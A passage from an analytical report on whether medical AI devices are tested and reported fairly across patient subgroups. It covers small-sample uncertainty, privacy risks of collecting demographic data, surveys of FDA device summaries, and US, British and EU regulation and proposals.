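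Small test groups make all these results uncertain. At two of the 12 hospitals, a test set of 400 would include only about six or seven Black patients, so a single prediction could change the accuracy measured for them by about 15 points. The researchers repeated each test on five splits of the data, but the splits drew on the same small pool of patients. Without recalibration, the best and worst changes for Black patients were +4.2 and −4.1. Random variation among a dozen hospitals could produce a similarly symmetric pattern.

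The same problem affects their second dataset, MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. They used emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources and predicted deaths in hospital. Adding emergency patients to the urgent ones lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one person.

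The study is a good reason not to assume that extra data will help a group. It is weaker evidence that the selection rules never work, because with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a useful rule.

### Should better representation always come first?

Despite these cases, one could argue that hospitals should start by collecting more data on neglected groups. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records of Black patients and their illnesses to expose the flaw in the cost label.

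That is a good reason to have enough test data, but it doesn't show that more training data is the right repair. The health system's records already contained the evidence that exposed the problem with the cost label, and the algorithm then needed a new label. A developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong is usually better off starting with a modest sample with carefully checked outcomes than a large one with the same doubtful labels. The developer can use the modest sample to check whether the label is accurate in each group, then decide whether to pay for data on more patients. If there are no data on a group at all, the developer has to collect some first.

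The order matters because collecting subgroup data puts patients at risk. To compare groups, a hospital has to record traits such as race, skin tone, disability or sexual orientation, and a leak could expose people to discrimination or embarrassment. The risk is greatest for the smallest groups, which also most need better data. One hospital in the eICU study had only three Asian patients among 2,529. The hospital isn't named in the data, but anyone who identified it and knew an Asian person treated there could narrow that person's medical record down to one of three.

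Gulamali and colleagues warn that singling out protected groups for data collection raises ethical concerns because of a long history of mistrust. Mistrust can also bias the data. If the people with the most reason to worry are the most likely to refuse, the sample will represent them least well, and a hospital that presses them harder to take part may make this worse.

Protecting privacy can also make it harder to check algorithms for fairness. Drenkow and colleagues could not share the doctors' notes they used because they contained identifying information, so other researchers can rerun the code only on different data. In their intensive care dataset, they combined or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients, such as Guatemalan and Honduran. They did this to have enough examples for the analysis, but hospitals often merge small groups to protect privacy as well. Whatever the reason,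 combining or dropping these categories hides any problem that affects only Honduran patients.

Hospitals can reduce the risk without giving up subgroup results. For example, they can store sensitive traits separately from the ordinary medical record, or test a model on their own computers and share only the totals. Synthetic patients, computer-generated to resemble real ones, could spare some people from sharing their data. Gulamali and colleagues caution that they don't necessarily replace high-quality data, because large models can deteriorate when trained on generated data. Synthetic patients are even less suitable for testing, because they can't reveal a model's errors in a group that the generator had little data on.

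## What subgroup evidence AI devices publish and regulators ask for

A hospital that buys an AI device usually can't examine the records its developers used, so it depends on published evidence. That evidence may show who took part in a test, how accurate the device was for each group, or whether patients did better when staff used it. Surveys of AI devices report worrying percentages for all three, which are easy to confuse.

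### What the surveys counted

In *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the summaries that the FDA published when it authorized 692 AI devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 153 summaries (22.1%) gave any demographic information about the patients in the test data, and 25 (3.6%) gave race or ethnicity. The paper's discussion section gives the race or ethnicity figure as 14.5%, but its own counts support 3.6%. Six summaries gave socioeconomic information, and 435 didn't give the number of people in the test.

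These figures measure how often companies or the FDA disclosed participants' demographics, not how many people from each group took part. A summary that listed three Black patients out of 500 would still count as reporting race.

For their review of radiology software, Walston and colleagues searched a register of AI products sold in Europe and a database of medical papers in November 2024. They found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products on outside patients. Of these studies, 392 (72%) gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14%) also gave the product's performance in those groups.

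| Trait | Studies giving the size of each group | Studies also giving performance in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 (81%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 79 of 545 (14%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 (8%) | 8 (1.5%) |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where comparing men and women makes no sense. In 307 of the remaining studies, the researchers knew how many men and women they had tested but didn't report results for each sex. Many could have done so without recruiting anyone else. Most studies lack even the number of people tested in each racial group.

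The 77 studies that reported both group sizes and results covered 52 products, so a buyer could find no such study for the other 200. More than half of the products (135) had only one published study of any kind.

Walston and colleagues found no evidence that performance reporting had improved over time. They estimated that the odds of a study including it rose by 3.9% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise. The data therefore can't rule out progress, but it would be slow. Even if the odds rose by 12.7% a year, a share of 14% would take ten years to reach about 35%. Studies did become more likely to report how many patients were in each group, mainly because more of them divided patients by age, but there was no such increase for race.

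Company funding made no detectable difference to subgroup reporting either. But the interval for that estimate runs from about half the odds to nearly twice the odds, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether companies are hiding bad results.

Neither survey shows whether AI devices help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time instead of using old records. Twelve had posted results, and three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital.

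Lunde also reports that only 12 devices had peer-reviewed publications, which seems to conflict with the radiology review, where 252 products had published studies. Some of those products may be sold only in Europe, but the main reason for the difference is probably that Lunde counted publications connected to registered trials, while Walston and colleagues counted any published test of a product's performance.

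The figure of three in 1,357 probably overstates the problem, because not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. If software only sharpens a scan, a test of image quality may be enough. But software that decides which patients a doctor sees first could be accurate and still do no good if staff ignored it or had no time to act on it.

An outcome trial can also include too few patients from a small group to show whether a device helps them. Suppose a device cuts the share of patients who return to hospital from 20% to 15%. A trial with about 900 patients using the device and 900 without it would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If 13% of the patients were Black, it would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the same benefit among them. More trials would therefore fill the gap that Lunde describes, but not necessarily the one that Walston and colleagues found.

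### American law and FDA advice

Federal law requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is reasonably safe and effective, or that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The second route, 510(k), is the most common. Neither standard mentions subgroups. Shabani and Rahimzadeh (2025) point out in *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review* that the rules don't require diverse data in clinical evaluations.

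When a new device is judged by its equivalence to an older one, it can repeat the older device's gaps. Suppose the older device catches 90% of cases overall, but nobody has checked how it does in women. A new device that also catches 90% overall looks equivalent, even if both catch only 80% of cases in women.

Most of what the FDA says about subgroups is in guidance, which is not binding, so a company may use another approach that meets the legal standard. But reviewers can ask for more information before they authorize a device, so a company that ignores the guidance risks a delay.

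The FDA's 2017 guidance on age, race and ethnicity recommends that device studies include "representative proportions" of the relevant groups, in line with the people who will use the device. The FDA still referred manufacturers to this guidance in 2025. As the oximeter examples showed, a study could follow this recommendation exactly and still include too few people from a small group to detect a serious gap.

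The FDA published final guidance on sex-specific data in device studies in April 2025, encouraging companies to include more women. Citeline's *FDA Scrubs 'Gender' From Final Guidance On Sex-Specific Data* reported that the guidance no longer uses the word "gender". In December, the FDA released a broader draft, *Study of Sex Differences in the Clinical Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025), which covers drugs as well as devices and includes recommendations on analyzing results by sex.

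### The draft for AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is the most detailed American text on subgroups in medical AI. It recommends that manufacturers describe how well their training and test data represent the intended patients. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and using at least three sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate.

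Manufacturers should also plan subgroup analyses before they see the results. These analyses should generally cover sex, age, race and ethnicity, hospital, stage or type of disease, and brand of equipment. If a manufacturer has no demographic information, it should explain why and describe how it has controlled the resulting risk.

Other recommendations call for companies to describe how they established each patient's true condition and how uncertain that judgment is. If doctors supplied the diagnoses, this includes how much they disagreed. These disclosures might reveal labels that are unreliable for everyone, but they would be less likely to expose a misleading label that hospitals record accurately, such as health care costs.

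The draft also touches on treatment, because it recommends testing some devices together with the people who use them. In a reader study, for example, doctors interpret scans with and without the software. The study could show whether doctors overrule the software more often for one group of patients, if the company also breaks down those results by group.

Under the draft, a subgroup needs enough patients for adequate statistical power only if the company makes a specific claim about performance in that subgroup. Otherwise, the company should try to include "reasonable numbers" so that the results are meaningful.

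Suppose a test includes 20 Black patients with a disease and the device catches 18 of them. The company can report a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so a small test favors the company. The FDA's oximeter draft avoids this problem by making manufacturers show with statistical confidence that any gap is within a limit. A similar rule for all AI devices would be much harder to write because the agency would need a sensible limit for every disease and task.

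Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, has described the expectations more strongly than the draft does. According to MedTech Dive (2026), she told a conference in April that developers must train every AI algorithm on data that match its intended patients and should also validate it on such patients. The draft contains recommendations, which the agency has been slow to finalize. MedTech Dive reported that they were on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026 the agency moved them to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, Taylor reported, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI. The FDA (2026) had already published a discussion paper in August asking for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before and after they go on sale.

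### Software that avoids review

None of this advice applies to software that doesn't count as a medical device. Federal law excludes decision support software from that category if it meets four criteria. Among other things, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, must support a clinician's decision rather than issue a directive, and must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

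The FDA interprets these criteria in guidance, which it loosened on January 6, 2026. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes several changes. Vital signs from a single moment, such as those a nurse records at a visit, generally don't count by themselves as the kind of pattern that makes software a device. If only one treatment is clinically appropriate, software may recommend it alone without the FDA enforcing its device rules. The agency also dropped its discussion of urgent decisions and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. On January 7, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

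An oximeter for medical use is still a device. But a program that uses one recorded oxygen reading, along with a patient's age and laboratory results, to recommend a drug could fall outside FDA enforcement if it met the other criteria. Its developers would then not have to show the agency whether the recommendation was equally good for patients with dark skin, whose oxygen reading may be too high.

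The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products at the same time. Under the new version, products that monitor oxygen saturation during recreation can avoid device regulation if the company makes no medical claims. A watch for hikers could therefore reach the market without the skin tone tests that the FDA has proposed for medical oximeters. That is reasonable if people use it only for hiking, but during a pandemic some would probably use it to decide whether to go to a hospital.

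Supporters of the changes argue that clearer and lighter rules bring useful products to patients sooner and at lower cost. This could also benefit neglected groups, especially in places with few doctors. But without review or published results, it would be hard to tell which groups benefited.

### A law that has not started

In 2022, Congress required companies to submit a diversity action plan before a pivotal study, the main study behind an application. The plan must include enrollment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, the reasons for those goals and how the company will meet them, according to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*. AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* notes that the law covers device studies whether or not they need the FDA's permission to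 test an experimental device. For studies that don't need permission, the company would attach the plan to its marketing application, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Delivers Long-Anticipated Guidance on Diversity Action Plans*.

However, the duty applies only to studies that start enrolling people at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, according to FDA Law Blog's *Better Late Than Never* (2024). The agency published a draft in June 2024, took it off its website in January 2025 after executive orders against diversity programs, and restored it the next month under a court order. It then missed the June 2025 deadline for a final version. *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), by the trial recruitment company DecenTrialz, reported on August 27 that there was still no final guidance. The law has not been repealed, but no company has to comply with it yet. Some members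 of Congress asked the FDA in July to put it into effect.

DecenTrialz says FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025) has effectively replaced the draft. This guidance recommends ways to enroll a representative population, but it covers only drugs and biological products, so it can't fill the gap for devices. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) says the guidance doesn't explicitly mention diversity but deals with many of the same traits, as well as others such as where people live.

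Even an active law might miss much of medical AI. The imaging division of AdvaMed, a trade group for device companies, told the FDA that most imaging products don't need clinical studies before review, according to RAPS's *Risk and data availability key to regulating health equity in device development*. Radiology accounted for 77% of the AI devices that Muralidharan and colleagues examined. A plan with enrollment goals is of little use when developers test a product on archived hospital scans. Such a plan also doesn't require the company to publish how well the device worked for each group.

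### Britain and the European Union

Britain's health secretary commissioned an independent review after the pandemic drew attention to the oximeter. Its report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Equity in Medical Devices* (2023), also covers AI devices and genetic risk scores. The panel, chaired by Margaret Whitehead, concluded that the bias it found was largely unintentional and called the evidence of harm from AI devices "patchy, though indicative".

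They hold that a fair device should work equally well for all relevant groups, and that if differences are unavoidable, someone should understand them and compensate for them. They trace bias in AI to several points in development, starting with the choice of which health problems to work on. More representative data would not change that choice, since developers could build a fair tool for a disease that mainly affects people who already get good care.

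The panel wanted regulators to have the resources to assess equity when they approve a device and after it goes on sale. It also argued that poverty is by far the biggest driver of health inequity in Britain, across all ethnic groups. Device evidence on poverty is especially weak. Fewer than 1% of the American summaries contained socioeconomic information, and Walston and colleagues looked only at sex, age and race or ethnicity.

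The British government broadly accepted the recommendations in its March 2024 response. This policy commitment did not by itself give manufacturers a new legal duty to publish results by group.

The European Union's written rules go further. Its AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. The data used to train and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must consider the groups they intend the system to be used on, and look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. These errors and biases can come from measurement as well as from missing patients.

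These data duties are law, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply to medical devices. Shabani and Rahimzadeh give August 2, 2026 as the date when most of the Act takes effect. The 2024 text set a later date, August 2, 2027, for AI in products such as medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028.

It is also unclear how much data they will require. Shabani and Rahimzadeh note that the Act doesn't define how to interpret representativeness. The EU's separate rules for laboratory tests mention how well a study represents the target population, but they don't define how to interpret this either. Shabani and Rahimzadeh think the target population is probably one equivalent to Europe's as a whole.

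European privacy law adds another difficulty by restricting the collection of data on health, race and ethnicity. The AI Act allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only with safeguards and when other data won't suffice. A company could reasonably be unsure whether collecting patients' ethnicity is safer than leaving it out.

### Should fairness decide whether a device is approved?

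Shabani and Rahimzadeh propose that regulators examine fairness directly at a checkpoint during approval, which could take one of several forms. Research ethics boards and the committees that control access to health data may already consider fairness, but regulators rarely see their reviews.

In the airport model, a device must pass a fairness test, much as a passenger must clear security, so every approved device would meet a minimum standard. In the fast-track model, safe and effective devices that score well on fairness get a quicker review, while the rest go through the ordinary process. In the labeling model, each device carries something like a nutrition label, with facts about its data, testing and limitations. Shabani and Rahimzadeh take this idea from the legal scholar Sara Gerke.

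They acknowledge that each has a drawback. Regulators would have to agree on a measure of fairness before they could run the airport model. The fast track would leave the slower devices as unfair as before, and companies might choose measures that can't be compared. A label helps only if doctors and patients can interpret it.

A regulator could easily choose the wrong measure. The heart model that Bissoto and colleagues tested was less accurate for Black patients overall but missed a smaller share of their enlarged hearts. A check based on accuracy might reject the model, while one based on missed cases would pass it. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about a device with too little data on a group. Passing it would reward manufacturers for small studies, but rejecting it could deny everyone a useful tool, including that group.

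The device industry objects mainly to the timing of requests for subgroup evidence. In August 2024, the FDA asked for comments on a paper about health equity in device studies, in which it suggested that companies consider how a disease and a device's effects vary across the population. RAPS reported that the drug and device company AbbVie called this "a higher bar of data analysis" than the draft on diversity action plans had set. When a company plans a study, there may be little information on how a disease differs between groups, and none on how the new device will affect them. AbbVie suggested that companies instead analyze the results by group during the study. It also wanted lighter requirements for well-understood types of device with little risk of such differences. AdvaMed supported the goal of health equity but argued that the issues vary by device and study.

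This is a good argument against making companies predict differences before they have tested anything, but a weaker one against making them measure differences. By the standard that Walston and colleagues used, a company testing tuberculosis software needs about 139 women with tuberculosis whether or not the software works worse for women, so it doesn't have to predict the result. The analysis by group that AbbVie itself suggested needs those women too, so a company has to plan to include them before it starts testing.

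Finding enough patients can still be a serious obstacle. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis and a group makes up 2% of patients, a company that enrolls everyone who comes in would have to test nearly 70,000 people to find 139 cases in that group. Developers who use stored X-rays can find confirmed cases more easily by searching several hospitals' archives. The industry's point is therefore much stronger for new studies of rare conditions than for the radiology software that makes up most of the market.

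The labeling model seems the best place to start. The FDA's draft already recommends that labels describe a device's performance and suggests a summary called a model card. If the label also gave the number of patients in each group and the range of plausible results, the company in the earlier example would have to print "70% to 97%" next to its 90%. The company could still sell the device, but a hospital with many Black patients could ask for better evidence or choose a competitor. For devices where a missed case can kill, such as those deciding who gets urgent care, a required minimum like the airport model is easier to justify.

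### What is left to hospitals

Most of these measures deal with representation before a device goes on sale. They do much less about what happens when staff use it.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on age, race and ethnicity | Recommendation | Who takes part, and reporting by group |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft recommendation | Training and test data, quality of the diagnoses, and some tests of doctors using the device |
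| US diversity action plans | Law, but not active | Enrollment goals |
| EU AI Act's data duties | Law, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Training and test data, including errors and bias |
| British review | Recommendations | The whole life of a device, including use after sale |
| Fairness checkpoint | Proposal | Evidence at the time of approval |

After a device goes on sale in the United States, its maker must maintain a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The oximeter reports showed that this reporting is poor at catching results that look normal but are wrong. The FDA's draft describes a better approach, in which the company tracks a device's performance and watches for changes in the patients or the data. But the agency generally doesn't require such a plan for 510(k) devices. Only 9% of the summaries that Muralidharan and colleagues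 read included a prospective study for monitoring after sale.

Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking, and they are better suited to some of it than the rest. They are well placed to find problems at the treatment stage, where they make decisions the manufacturer may never see. They set the cutoff, and they can see whether staff act on the same score more slowly for some patients than for others.

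A single hospital cannot easily measure accuracy in a small group of patients. If it sees 40 tuberculosis patients from a group each year, it needs about three and a half years to collect 139, and by then the company may have updated the software. Ten similar hospitals pooling their results would need about four months. ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, told the FDA that risk should determine which products get structured follow-up through registries or special studies, and that this is especially important for AI.

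In 2024, the US health department issued an antidiscrimination rule for hospitals and other health care providers that receive federal money. The rule required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The focus on inputs leaves a large gap, because an X-ray model that never receives a patient's race could still miss disease more often in Black patients, and hospitals searching for tools that use race would not find it.

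Hospitals that build their own models are both the developer and the user. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. Gottlieb argues that the government should neither regulate these models like commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. These hospitals have the patients' records and can see the treatment decisions, so they could check for unequal care more thoroughly than an outside manufacturer. But a model tested at one academic center may have been tested on few patients like those at a rural clinic, so separate rules would need to require another test before the model is used there.
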